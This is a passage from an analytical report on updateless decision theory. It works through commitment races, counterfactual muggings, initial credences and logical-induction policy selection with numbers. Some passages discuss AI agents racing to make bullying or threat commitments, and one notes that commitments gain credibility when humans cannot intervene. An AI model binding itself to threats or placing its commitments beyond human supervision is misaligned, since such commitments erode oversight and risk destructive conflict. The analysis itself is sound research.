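A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by committing before the others, and so before it has thought enough. The fuel example becomes one if we let each AI choose whether to commit to its own standard or wait. Assume that both know the possible payoffs but neither knows whether the other has committed. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide between the two solutions. If only one has committed, the other accepts its terms. Their expected payoffs, with K's first, are:

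| | N waits | N commits |
|---|---|---|
| K waits | 5.83, 8.33 | 5, 10 |
| K commits | 6.67, 6.67 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again. K gains 0.83 by committing if N waits and loses 5 by committing if N has committed too, so it should commit only if the chance that N has committed is below one in seven. N's threshold is one in five. If each puts the chance that the other has committed at 10 per cent, K expects 6 from committing and 5.75 from waiting, while N expects 9 and about 8.17, so both commit and get 0.

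Each AI calculated correctly but used a bad number. K could have found the mistake by noticing that N faced a similar choice and would probably reason similarly. But an AI that keeps thinking about its opponent may also work out that the opponent has already committed. Its best reply is then to give in, so by thinking longer it loses the advantage it was hoping for.

That is why "before" in a commitment race refers to the order of reasoning. Suppose K is built fifty years after N and commits without thinking about N. If N can predict K's design and works out K's commitment before settling its own, N will conform to it. K has then moved first, even though it was built later. Kokotajlo says that each agent learns about the others on its own subjective timeline, and at any point it adapts its choices to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore win the race by thinking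 less, provided the other can predict what it will do.

The agents would do better collectively if they learned about each other before committing. Kokotajlo compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to seize a pot or let it grow, and each is tempted to seize it before the other does. He says that AIs face the pressure to commit before they are clever enough, at least in the relevant respects, in answer to the objection that clever AIs would surely see a war coming.

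A commenter objected that agents lose flexibility by committing, so an agent able to bind itself completely should be even more reluctant to do so. Kokotajlo agreed that agents have to balance committing too soon against committing too late, but claimed that they will commit earlier than would be best for all of them together. An April 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), also disputes the time pressure that supposedly forces agents to commit so fast.

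The table partly supports the sceptics. K expects only a quarter of a point more from committing, so it should wait if learning about N is worth more than that. But K gains more from committing if it can demand more. If K can commit to taking 9, an N that has waited will accept the remaining 2 rather than get nothing, and committing is then worth 8.1 to K at the same odds. So how strongly agents are drawn into a race to commit depends on how readily the others give in. Kokotajlo makes his argument only about agents who care about expected consequences and not about how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, and they gain from bullying each other because the others are cowards.

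A human supervisor might catch a mistaken commitment, but supervision also makes the commitment less convincing. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI.

### The same war without a promise

Now suppose N never committed to anything. When it meets K and K demands 6.67, N asks what it would have committed to beforehand.

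If N imagines its earlier self as it really was, it imagines an agent that knows the Nash solution, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of meeting a committed opponent, and has never considered that an honest agent might use another standard. That earlier self would commit to demanding 10 and punishing anyone who refuses, so N now fights. In one way this is stranger than Kokotajlo's version, because N is free to stop and can see that K is not a bully, but still does what a self that could not see this would have chosen.

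Hypothetical pre-commitment was meant to spare agents from living by the commitments of a less clever self. It removes the hurry, because N can think after it meets K. But N gains nothing from the delay if it then asks what an ignorant agent would have chosen. If N reasoned better from its earlier self's beliefs, it could correct only mistakes that can be found by reasoning, such as the figure of 10 per cent. It could not learn which standards other agents actually use.

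N could add everything it now knows, including that K has committed to 6.67. Its imagined self would then accept 6.67, as it would have accepted 2 if K had committed to taking 9, and we are back with the agent who gives way to everything. What N seems to need is an earlier self who knows that decent agents use different standards, and roughly how many insist on theirs, but doesn't know what K has done. Such a self might decide to tolerate either solution and resist anything greedier. N would get 6.67 from K, which is less than it hoped for, and would still refuse an offer of 2. (Whether agents can write such tolerance into their commitments in advance is a question for later.)

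Even a good prior may lack this knowledge. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* grants that a prior can include the thought that the world is complicated and that one is probably missing a lot. This helps, but the contributor thinks any prior ends long before an agent knows enough to commit itself to something for ever. This seems right about N. Its earlier self could have suspected that it was missing something about fairness, but without knowing what was missing, it could not have worked out that it should accept two-thirds for K and refuse nine-tenths.

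Kokotajlo is relieved that he could not bind himself when he first resolved to be updateless. He writes that becoming updateless is like making a whole bunch of commitments at once, and the agent makes them all with the beliefs it has at the time. If it believes people will cave in to demands, it will make demands, and if it believes others have already committed to demands, it will cave in. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible.

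But when a commenter pressed him for details, he admitted that he had no "super clear example" of how updatelessness might lead to disaster, though he intended to work one out. He had no clear example from his own life either, only a nervous feeling, so his relief is weak evidence that the resolution would have harmed him. The case of the two AIs supports his worry better, since it at least shows how the harm could happen.

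### Foolish and unlucky commitments

A commitment that ends in a fight may still have been sound. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives but save more over the long term through the reputation it earns. If the government judged those odds correctly, a hostage's death is terrible, but the policy was still sound. The agent who pays Omega on tails has also lost despite a sound policy, and so has Parfit's threat-ignorer if the risk of a forgetful bomber was as small as he believed.

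We call a commitment unlucky if it was the best choice given accurate general knowledge but turned out badly, and foolish if the agent made it only because it lacked such knowledge. Gauthier's wider use of "foolish" would cover both. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the earlier chooser would still commit if it had the missing general knowledge but didn't know the outcome of the particular case.

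Whether N was right to commit depends on how many agents really do commit to a rival standard. If only one in ten do, N was right to expect 9 from committing and about 8.17 from waiting, and was unlucky to meet K. If six in ten do, committing was worth only 4 in expectation, and waiting about 7.33. N fights K and gets nothing in both cases, but only in the second was there something wrong with what the imagined self knew. An objector who uses this outcome to argue that hypothetical pre-commitment gave bad advice therefore still has to show that the second case was the actual one.

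N has the same difficulty, because meeting K is itself evidence about how many agents commit. Suppose N began 90 per cent confident that one agent in ten commits, and gave a 10 per cent chance that six in ten do. Its overall estimate was then 15 per cent, below the threshold of 20, so it would have committed. After meeting a committed K, N should raise the chance that six in ten commit from 10 to 40 per cent, which raises its overall estimate to 30. Because this is above the threshold, N's commitment now looks foolish, so N drops it and accepts K's terms.

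An N that reasons this way will keep its commitment only until it first meets someone who has committed against it. K can foresee this, so N might as well have made no commitment. Evidence from other agents' dealings would be safer, because K could not produce it just by making a demand.

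## Going back to an earlier set of beliefs

N dropped its commitment because its estimate of how many agents commit went up when K made a demand. If N had been required to use the estimate it held before meeting K, the demand could not have changed that estimate. The oldest proposals for specifying the imagined earlier choice work this way, ranking policies by a state of belief from before the encounter, whatever the agent has learned since.

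### Wei Dai's two formulas

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensor readings, and must return an output Y. It has a list of programs that the universe might be, some of which run the algorithm, and a utility function U over the ways those programs might run. It also has what Dai calls a mathematical intuition, which estimates how the programs would run if the algorithm returned Y for X.

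McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out. Let E be one possible set of histories, with a history for each program, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability of those histories if the algorithm answers X with Y. Version 1.0 of the theory picks the Y with the highest value of

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over every E.

Version 1.0 doesn't use X to rule out programs that don't fit it and scale up the probabilities of the rest, as an ordinary Bayesian would. A program that never gives the algorithm the input X, and doesn't depend on its answer to X, adds the same amount to the value of every answer, so the algorithm can ignore it. In counterfactual mugging, the agent never sees tails if the coin lands heads, but Omega's prediction in that case depends on what the agent would do on seeing tails. Heads therefore stays in the sum at its original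 weight of one half, and the agent pays.

The agent can still learn from what it sees, because the rules it chooses among may use observations even though it ignores them when ranking the rules. In another of Dai's examples, somebody draws balls one by one from an urn of five red and five white, and the agent gives the probability that each will be red. The rule that ranks best before the first draw is to give the share of red among the remaining balls. The agent therefore answers 1/2, then 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, just as a Bayesian would, although it never changes the weights it gave to the possible orders of the balls.

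This answers what the agent should do with a general lesson it draws from the case at hand, a question left open by the box that holds either Omega or No-mega. The agent ranks policies by its starting odds, which were even, so it refuses to pay Omega, although it has learned from the meeting that such boxes hold Omega nine times in ten. Now suppose it opens a second box of the same kind, whose predictor responds to what the agent would do after that first meeting. The agent can consider the rule "pay this time if the first box held Omega". In cases where the first box did hold Omega, the odds favour paying at the second, so the agent pays. It therefore applies the lesson to later boxes but not to the one it learned from. If the starting odds were badly wrong, the agent loses out at the first box but can correct the mistake at the second.

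### What the agent believes about itself

In version 1.0, one harmful kind of belief affects the ranking. The forum's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an example in which somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

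The agent should take $20 on both sides. But version 1.0 considers one input at a time, so it has to estimate what it would do on the other side. Suppose it assigns probability *r* to its other self choosing $20, and thinks its own choice doesn't affect this. Then choosing $20 has an expected value of 20*r* and choosing $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*), so the agent takes $10 if *r* is below one third. Its other self reasons the same way and also takes $10, so the low estimate is correct.

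Dai corrected this in February 2010. In version 1.1, the agent considers every function *f* from inputs to outputs, with M(*f*, E) as the probability of E if the agent implements the whole of *f*, and finds the *f* with the highest value of

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

It looks up what *f* prescribes for X only after that. The coin example has four such functions. Two give different answers on the two sides and earn nothing, one earns $10, and one earns $20. The agent's low opinion of its other self no longer matters. This is the sum V(π) from the beginning of the report in different notation.

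In both versions, the prior consists of the list of programs and the probabilities in M. McAllister includes these among the things somebody has to specify before there is an algorithm to run, and notes that Dai doesn't explain exactly how the mathematical intuition works. For an AI, a programmer would specify them. A comment under Dai's post suggested defining the right output as whatever the AI's creator would have entered in a giant table of best answers, given enough time to write one. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory, but it does at least specify whose beliefs count and from what date, namely the creator's when the code was written. A person has no such date and needs some substitute for it.

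### Acting on estimated initial credences

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) offers a substitute as part of an argument about agents who cannot bind themselves. His main example is Satan's Apple, which he takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

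If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to stopping after some finite number of pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with how she decides and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham answers that this only means she would do well in a different situation. He wants a rule for an Eve who can't bind herself, and under his rule she does what she would have bound herself to do.

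Meacham calls degrees of belief credences. For each strategy, meaning a full set of instructions for every decision the agent might face, he adds up

Σ *ic*(*w* : strategy) × *iu*(*w*)

over all possible worlds *w*. Here *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences, given that it follows the strategy, and *iu* for its initial utilities. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and does what it prescribes. It needs no willpower, and it need not have planned anything in advance. Meacham contrasts his rule with Gauthier's on both points.

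An agent may not know what its initial credences were, so Meacham also gives a second formula:

Σ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) × Σ *ic*ᵢ(*w* : strategy) × *u*(*w*)

The outer sum runs over the credences the agent might have started with, each weighted by how likely the agent now thinks it is. The agent's current utilities, *u*, replace its initial ones.

Suppose an agent about to open one of the boxes can't remember how common it once thought No-mega was. It thinks its original estimate was equally likely to have been 10 per cent or 60 per cent, which averages 35. Paying Omega is then worth about 3,218 dollars and refusing 3,500, so it should refuse. If it now finds an old diary showing that it started at 10 per cent, it should pay, since paying is worth 4,455 and refusing 1,000. The diary changes what the agent should do even though it contains information only about the agent's earlier beliefs, not about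 the boxes.

Meacham admits that his rules have some counterintuitive results, including one about an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under his rules she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. If a sober evening there is worth 2 to her, staying at home 0 and a relapse −10, and she is 80 per cent likely to relapse, she expects to lose 7.6 by following this advice. The imagined chooser has left out what the alcoholic knows about her own weakness. Leaving out the agent's opinion of itself helped in the case of the $10 and $20, because the same reasoning determines the agent's answer whichever way the coin lands. But nothing guarantees that the drinker will still be following the strategy once she is in the bar.

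### Whose first beliefs

The word "initial" causes more trouble. In a footnote, Meacham considers three things it might mean.

The earlier set of beliefs could be the first credences the agent actually had. Meacham is uncomfortable with this, since he sees no reason to prefer the agent's first credences to its last, for example. It is also hard to apply to a person, because the formula requires a credence in every world under every strategy, and an infant has no opinion on whether strangers honour their bets. We could start instead from the first age at which someone has usable beliefs, perhaps six or seven, but those beliefs may be poor.

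Suppose that as a child the agent was convinced that strangers use crooked coins, put the chance of tails at 99.5 per cent, and would not have changed its mind whatever the evidence. Under those beliefs, a policy of paying Omega is worth −99.50 + 50 = −49.50 dollars, so the adult refuses to pay, although it has known for decades that the coin is fair. A more open-minded child would be less of a problem, because it would favour the strategy "pay if you have since learned that the coin is fair", which the adult could follow.

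A second possibility, which Meacham finds more attractive, is what philosophers call ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. This gets rid of the infant. It might also seem to leave the agent too ignorant to choose well, but Alice's game of Chicken shows that this need not happen. Suppose her ur-prior gives even odds that 5 per cent or 30 per cent of predictors are crazy, and she expects to see a sound survey of how predictors treat people who never give way. Her expected losses are then:

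- 1.75 if she always stands firm;
- 1 if she always gives way;
- 0.75 if she stands firm when the survey finds 5 per cent and gives way when it finds 30.

So she commits to following the survey. If her ur-prior includes how predictors respond to strategies, she would not commit to following her own record of dares in the same way, because she could see that being ready to give way would itself lead to many more dares in the record.

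An ur-prior of this quality would avoid both of Kokotajlo's failures in Alice's case, but she needs a way to get one. Some Bayesians hold that there is one correct ur-prior for everybody, so Alice must find out what it is. Others allow different people to have different ones, so she must use her own, even if it is strange. Either way, the ur-prior must already include the possibilities that matter. For example, an N that had never thought of a second standard of fairness could not have planned to consult a survey about it.

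Meacham's third reading, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Much depends on what that situation includes. If it includes the fact that the coin landed tails, the ideal subject refuses Omega just as an ordinary one would. If it leaves out everything the agent has learned about coins and predictors, we return to the ur-prior. For anything in between, we would have to decide which facts the ideal subject may know, which is the question Kokotajlo originally asked.

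### Forgetting one bit

A LessWrong commenter, replying to a bargaining problem that Dai posted in March 2012, suggested that the agent doesn't need to go back to any earlier time. In the commenter's view, versions of an agent that have to act together need a state of knowledge they now share, whether or not they ever shared it in the past.

The agent first works out which versions of itself have to coordinate. It sets aside any knowledge they don't all share and uses the rest to choose a joint strategy. It then restores what it set aside to see which part of the strategy applies to it.

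In counterfactual mugging, there are two versions of the agent, one for tails and one for heads, and they differ only in one bit of information, how the coin fell. The agent must set aside both that bit and Omega's request for money, which also reveals the result. It keeps its knowledge that the coin is fair and Omega is honest, as well as its skill at arithmetic. It therefore assigns even odds to heads and tails, and pays. An adult who once believed coins were crooked also pays, because neither version still holds that belief.

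For an agent with sensible initial credences that has always updated correctly, Meacham's rule gives the same answer by a longer route. The best strategy says what to do after learning that the coin is fair and Omega honest, and since the agent has learned this on both sides, the odds between heads and tails are again even. The two rules come apart when the agent started out with bad credences, and then the smaller removal seems better. (Dai's own problem turned on a digit of pi, which both parties could compute, so the commenter would have kept it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent should be as updateless about such facts as about coins.)

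The rule also works for Alice up to a point. The version of her who sees the predictor dare must coordinate with the version who sees it swerve. She sets aside the predictor's move and keeps her estimate that 5 per cent of predictors are crazy, so she stands firm. But both versions share her record of past games. If her own readiness to give way has filled that record with dares, and she has misread it, the rule does not correct the mistake and she gives way. To avoid this, she would also need to coordinate with the versions of herself who played those earlier games, who had no such record.

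### When two removals are equally small

The commenter's rule doesn't determine which versions of the agent have to coordinate. This isn't a problem in the plain mugging, where there is only one other version to consider, but there are more in the box case with two predictors. Suppose Omega and No-mega are equally likely, and the agent has just found Omega in the box and learned that the coin landed tails.

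If it had met Omega on heads, its payment would have depended on what it does now. The same is true if it had met No-mega, which rewards anyone who would refuse Omega on tails. One fact separates the agent from its version on heads, and one fact separates it from its version facing No-mega. Each removal has its own result:

| What the agent sets aside | Paying is worth | Refusing is worth |
|---|---|---|
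| How the coin fell | $4,950 | $0 |
| Which predictor it met | −$50 | $5,000 |
| Both | $2,475 | $5,000 |

The first two removals each delete one bit but lead to opposite advice, so an agent told to forget as little as possible could justify either choice.

The natural reply is that the agent must coordinate with every version of itself whose outcome depends on what it does here. It then sets aside both how the coin landed and which predictor it met, and refuses. Refusing seems right at these odds, but the argument has changed. The agent still has a probability to use for the coin, because it knows the coin is fair, but it may have no such probability for the predictor. If the meeting has convinced it that nine boxes in ten hold Omega, it needs the even odds it held beforehand, so it has to go back to an earlier belief after all.

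The removal of knowledge also has no natural limit. A third predictor might reward people who pay on tails but would refuse No-mega, and a fourth might punish them. Each predictor the agent takes seriously gives it another version of itself to coordinate with and another fact to set aside. The commenter accepted that in the most general case, agents would coordinate using only what they could work out by pure inference. In that case, even the smallest sufficient removal takes away all the agent's evidence and leaves it with the ur-prior.

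### A position that forgets

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached the same difficulty in 2021 through evidential decision theory, on which an agent chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. He was troubled by a case from *Functional Decision Theory*. A reliable predictor finds out whether your house has termites, which would cost you a million dollars. She writes to you only if exactly one of two things is true: you will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter, or you have termites. Once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent news because it means you almost certainly have no termites, so an evidential agent pays.

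Before any letter arrives, however, one would commit to refusing. People who would pay are as likely to have termites as people who would refuse. But if 1 per cent of houses have termites, those who would pay receive letters in the 99 per cent of cases where the house is sound, so their policy costs them an extra 990 dollars on average.

Carlsmith suspects that any attractive version of evidential decision theory will need something like this, a policy that you would have wanted to commit to "from some epistemic position that 'forgets' information you now know". His wording covers both Meacham's initial credences and the commenter's one bit. He says he doesn't know how to choose which information to forget.

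He asks whether we should go back to before the aliens invaded, in one of his examples, or to childhood, or to before we were born. Many people belonged as children to a religion they now reject, and would not want the commitments that went with it. We could imagine a superintelligent version of the child, but we would again have to remove some of its knowledge, such as what a predictor has put in a box. There may also never have been a time when anyone had the knowledge we want to keep without the knowledge we want to remove.

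This last doubt counts against a rule requiring the agent to return to its own earlier beliefs, but not against the commenter's rule, which constructs a position that no one needs to have held. Under either rule, we still need a reason to choose one position over another.

Carlsmith also worries that we could choose a position and still not know what it recommends. Perhaps Parfit's hitchhiker should pay in town, or perhaps a soul waiting to be born would commit to refusing such lifts, so that its younger self would think twice about setting out across a desert. Normally we could reject a bad answer because it throws away money for certain, but an agent that pays Omega on tails has already agreed to do that. Carlsmith doesn't think this rules out the approach, though he points out that it is easier to do something stupid without such a check.

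### Restoring earlier values

So far the imagined earlier self has had different beliefs from the agent but usually the same goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo finds this suspicious. He asks how the agent could know what it cares about if it goes so far back that it no longer knows who or where it is. He concludes that it may have to restore earlier preferences along with the earlier beliefs, including any preferences about how its values should develop.

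Meacham's two formulas differ on this question, since the first uses initial utilities and the second uses current ones. He mentions an agent who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings but will later value only money. Under the first formula, she should keep promoting happiness after her values change. Under the second, she should collect money. Most of us will prefer the first result. But if she instead begins as a miser and comes to care about other people, the first formula has her hoard money for the rest of her life, because her earlier self would have committed her to it.

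Dai's original theory avoids this conflict by assuming that preferences never change. A commenter replying to Ngo explained that returning to an earlier state of belief was partly meant to protect the preferences held in that state. If the agent's values later drifted, its designers would have considered the new values a fault. This makes sense for a machine whose makers are confident that they gave it the right goals, but few people would say that they had the right goals at age six.

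Ngo also considered an earlier self that doesn't yet know what it will value and chooses a policy for all the values it might acquire. He saw that this self would need to weigh satisfying one set of values against satisfying another, and that there is no standard way to do so. A variant of the mugging shows how much the weights matter. A woman who was once undecided between devoting herself to forests and to coral reefs chose forests. Omega asks her for $100 of the money she would spend on forests. Had she chosen reefs, Omega would have given $10,000 to the reefs if it predicted that she would pay after choosing forests.

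Let *v* be the value the undecided woman would place on a dollar for reefs in a life devoted to reefs, relative to a dollar for forests in a life devoted to forests. A policy of paying was then worth −50 + 5,000*v* to her, so she would have committed to it if *v* was more than 0.01. That threshold seems low, so perhaps she should pay. But suppose she had been undecided between kindness and cruelty, and weighed them equally. By the same calculation, she should now take $100 from a children's hospital because Omega would have spent $10,000 on cruelty if she had turned out cruel. Ngo is willing to lose out in some such exchanges, but he says it would be "nuts" to hand over one's resources to something that wants to maximise pain.

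Preferences about how one's values should change can help here. A child who hopes to grow up wiser would presumably want the adult's values to prevail, so an agent that restores the child's preferences ends up deferring to its present ones. But the miser may have hoped never to soften. The reformed woman can avoid going back to the miser's values only by excluding them on the grounds that they were worse, which she has learned since. So she needs to keep that judgement, just as she needs to keep her knowledge that the coin is fair.

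But if an agent may set aside its earlier values whenever it now thinks them worse, it can get out of almost any commitment. In the desert, Parfit's hitchhiker wants to live and hardly cares about money. Once he is safe in town, money matters to him again. If he may dismiss what he wanted in the desert as panic, he won't pay the driver for the ride, and a driver who can foresee this won't pick him up.

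## Going back to an earlier stage of reasoning

The proposals so far return the agent to a time before it observed something. This is enough for a coin toss, because nobody can deduce the result. But an agent also learns by calculating, and a calculation can undo a commitment as thoroughly as an observation can.

### A mugging on a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the money.

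An agent that hasn't worked out the digit has no reason to think it odd rather than even, so a policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars, as before. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that reasoning or computation alone could settle. Once the agent calculates that the digit is 8, paying is worth −100 dollars. To get back to even odds, it has to set aside that calculation, because it could set aside everything it has observed, including Omega's request, and still arrive at 8.

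*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason for going back to an earlier stage of reasoning. Suppose an AI must write a program that will face Omega in its place, with the millionth digit of pi replacing the coin flip. The AI is too slow to compute the digit, but the program will be fast enough, and the AI gets the winnings. Deciding whether the program should pay Omega amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a program that pays. If the digit turns out to be even, the program pays anyway, although by then the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this conclusion startling, since the digit, unlike a coin flip, could never have turned out differently.

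However, the agent can't simply ignore arithmetic. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which records discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, compares the mugging with an ordinary bet on the same digit. If the bet is $100 at even money, an agent that guesses expects to gain nothing, while one that calculates the digit first wins $100. A rule to forget the digit would be right for the mugging but wrong for the bet. Before it knows the digit, the agent needs to decide what it will do with that knowledge.

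### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

To decide that early, the agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet settled, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose some distant digit of pi is a 7. Any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner that obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

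Their alternative is a logical inductor, a procedure that gives every mathematical statement a probability and refines these probabilities as it computes for longer. They describe it as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if true and nothing if false, and its price on day *n* is the inductor's probability for the statement at that stage. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The market counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it.

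Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for the claim "this digit is a 7" at ever later digits of pi. If about one such claim in ten is true, a trader who sold a share each time would make an average of 20 cents per sale, indefinitely. So a logical inductor's prices for this claim must settle near 10 cents at late digits, unless some efficient method predicts the digits. By the same reasoning, the price of "this digit is even" settles near 50 cents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent could similarly use such prices to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate, before anyone has a proof.

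All this concerns the long run. A trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad days, so a market could have arbitrary prices for the first million days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge having only poor bounds on how soon the prices become good, and they call their algorithm impractical. An agent that acts on early prices therefore risks relying on bad ones.

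### Choosing early and acting late

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes letting an inductor that has run only briefly make the imagined earlier choice. Suppose the agent has time to reach stage *n*. It also picks a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*). If *f* is the natural logarithm, for instance, an agent that can reach stage 1,000,000 makes its choice at about stage 14. The procedure has four steps:

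1. Run the inductor to stage *f*(*n*).
2. Use the prices at that stage to estimate how well the agent would do under each available policy, and choose the best.
3. Run the inductor on to stage *n*.
4. Give the chosen policy the prices at stage *n*, and do what it prescribes.

A policy here is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action. Writing *m* for *f*(*n*), the agent chooses the policy *p* with the highest value of

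E*ₘ*( U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p* )

where E*ₘ* is the expectation by the prices at stage *m*, and U(*x*) is what the agent receives in the *x*th decision problem. The formula uses an unspecified *x* because *n* may be too large a number for the early market to have begun trading statements about it.

The kept knowledge is whatever the inductor has worked out by stage *f*(*n*). Later discoveries still affect what the agent does, but only in the way chosen at that stage.

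The agent also sometimes follows a random policy. Otherwise it might wrongly believe that taking $10 instead of $5 would be a disaster, never take the $10, and so never discover its mistake. Demski lets the set of policies grow only slowly, because an agent that picks the highest of many poor estimates tends to pick an overestimate.

Now suppose the agent cannot yet work out Omega's digit at stage *f*(*n*). The prices at that stage put even and odd at about 50 cents each, so the agent chooses the policy "pay if the digit turns out even". At stage *n* it knows the digit is 8, and it pays. If someone offers it an even-money bet instead, the policy it chooses at the early stage is "bet according to the later prices", and it wins its $100. It gets both cases right without being told which facts to ignore. A commenter, Stuart Armstrong, asked whether the agent could just commit to ignoring the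 result of the coin. Demski replied that this would work as a special case, but that he didn't think all information could be neatly divided into things to ignore and things to update on.

### Cleverer than the predictor

Policy selection also helps an agent that can reason further than its predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. If it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000, it leaves the closed box empty. In Gary Drescher's version, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In Demski's form of that version, the predictor has time to reach only stage *g*(*n*), while the agent goes on to stage *n*.

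The agent can then simulate the predictor to find out what the closed box contains. Once it knows, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more than taking one, whether the closed box is full or empty. But the predictor can learn that agents of this kind take both, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000, while an agent too slow to run the simulation might have gotten $1,000,000.

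If *f*(*n*) is far enough below *g*(*n*), the predictor has time to repeat the agent's early choice and respond to it. The early state doesn't yet know what is in the box, but it can see that the predictor will respond to whatever policy it picks. Taking one box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so it picks one. At stage *n* the agent knows that the box is full and still leaves the $1,000 behind. (If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure, the agent can take one box with a probability just over 95 per cent and gain about $50 more on average.)

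In another of Demski's cases, the agent must choose its policy before it knows that it exists. Its creator wants a machine that plants flowers, and switches the agent on only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but never having existed would be worse for it. Once it knows it is running, it has nothing to gain by planting. It plants only if it chose its policy at a stage when it hadn't worked out whether the creator would run it. If the early state already contains sensory data or facts about the agent itself, there may be no such stage.

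Demski believes that the method fails on one problem however slowly *f* grows. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses while following a random policy. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 5, and being on the exploding bridge 0. The agent reasons that if it could prove crossing was worth 0, it would cross only at random, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would be worth 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement. So the agent proves that crossing is worth 0 and never chooses to cross. A sufficiently early stage of reasoning won't include the proof, but *f* keeps growing, so eventually the early stage includes it too. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

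### How early to stop

If the agent stops the inductor too late, the early state already knows the digit and refuses Omega, or knows what is in the box and takes both. This is the toothless failure again, caused by calculation instead of observation. A commenter on a later essay by Demski described playing Chicken against an agent that updates on what it can prove and has enough computing power to simulate its human opponent. The commenter would drive straight on, and the agent would work this out and swerve.

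If the agent stops too early, the inductor's prices may be arbitrary. An early inductor might put the chance of an even digit at 99.9 per cent for no reason, and the agent would then refuse to pay because it would expect to lose 89.90 dollars on average. The agent might also believe that Omega rewards people for refusing. By stage *n* the agent knows better, but the policy it is following may not use that knowledge.

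Demski says the agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become fairly sensible but before the critical information arrives. He calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. With a slower-growing *f*, the agent pays on easier digits but takes longer to reach reasonable policies. He considers this a real trade-off, since an agent that wants to pay on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He ends by asking whether there is a principled way to find the right stage. He would be surprised if there were, but also surprised if nothing formal could be said about it.

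Richard Ngo later suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto objected that the trade-off would remain. Demski answered Ngo that an AI that is too updateless may give up control to "entities which we don't think of as existing", while one that updates too much may miss the chance to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse that reason as it does. The first danger resembles paying Omega for the sake of a world where 8 is odd, except that the AI could be giving up everything it controls instead of $100.

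For some muggings, there is no right stage to go back to. Suppose Omega uses whether 4 is even as its coin. To compare the two policies, the agent has to work out that half of 10,000 minus half of 100 is 4,950, and an agent that can do this already knows that 4 is even.

There is a further difficulty when the critical information arrives in pieces. Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number at random. If the number is composite, Omega asks for $100, and if it is prime, it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been composite. About one number in 230 of this size is prime. The value of a policy of paying depends on how many easy tests the number has passed:

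| What the agent has worked out | Chance of a prime | Paying is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43% | −$56 |
| The number is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is odd and not a multiple of 3 | 1.30% | $32 |
| It is composite | 0% | −$100 |

An agent that stops after checking for factors of 2 refuses to pay, while one that also checks for factors of 3 pays, even though neither knows whether the number is prime. "Before the critical information arrives" describes each of the first three rows, so it doesn't determine whether the agent should pay.

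### Keeping what Omega leaves unchanged

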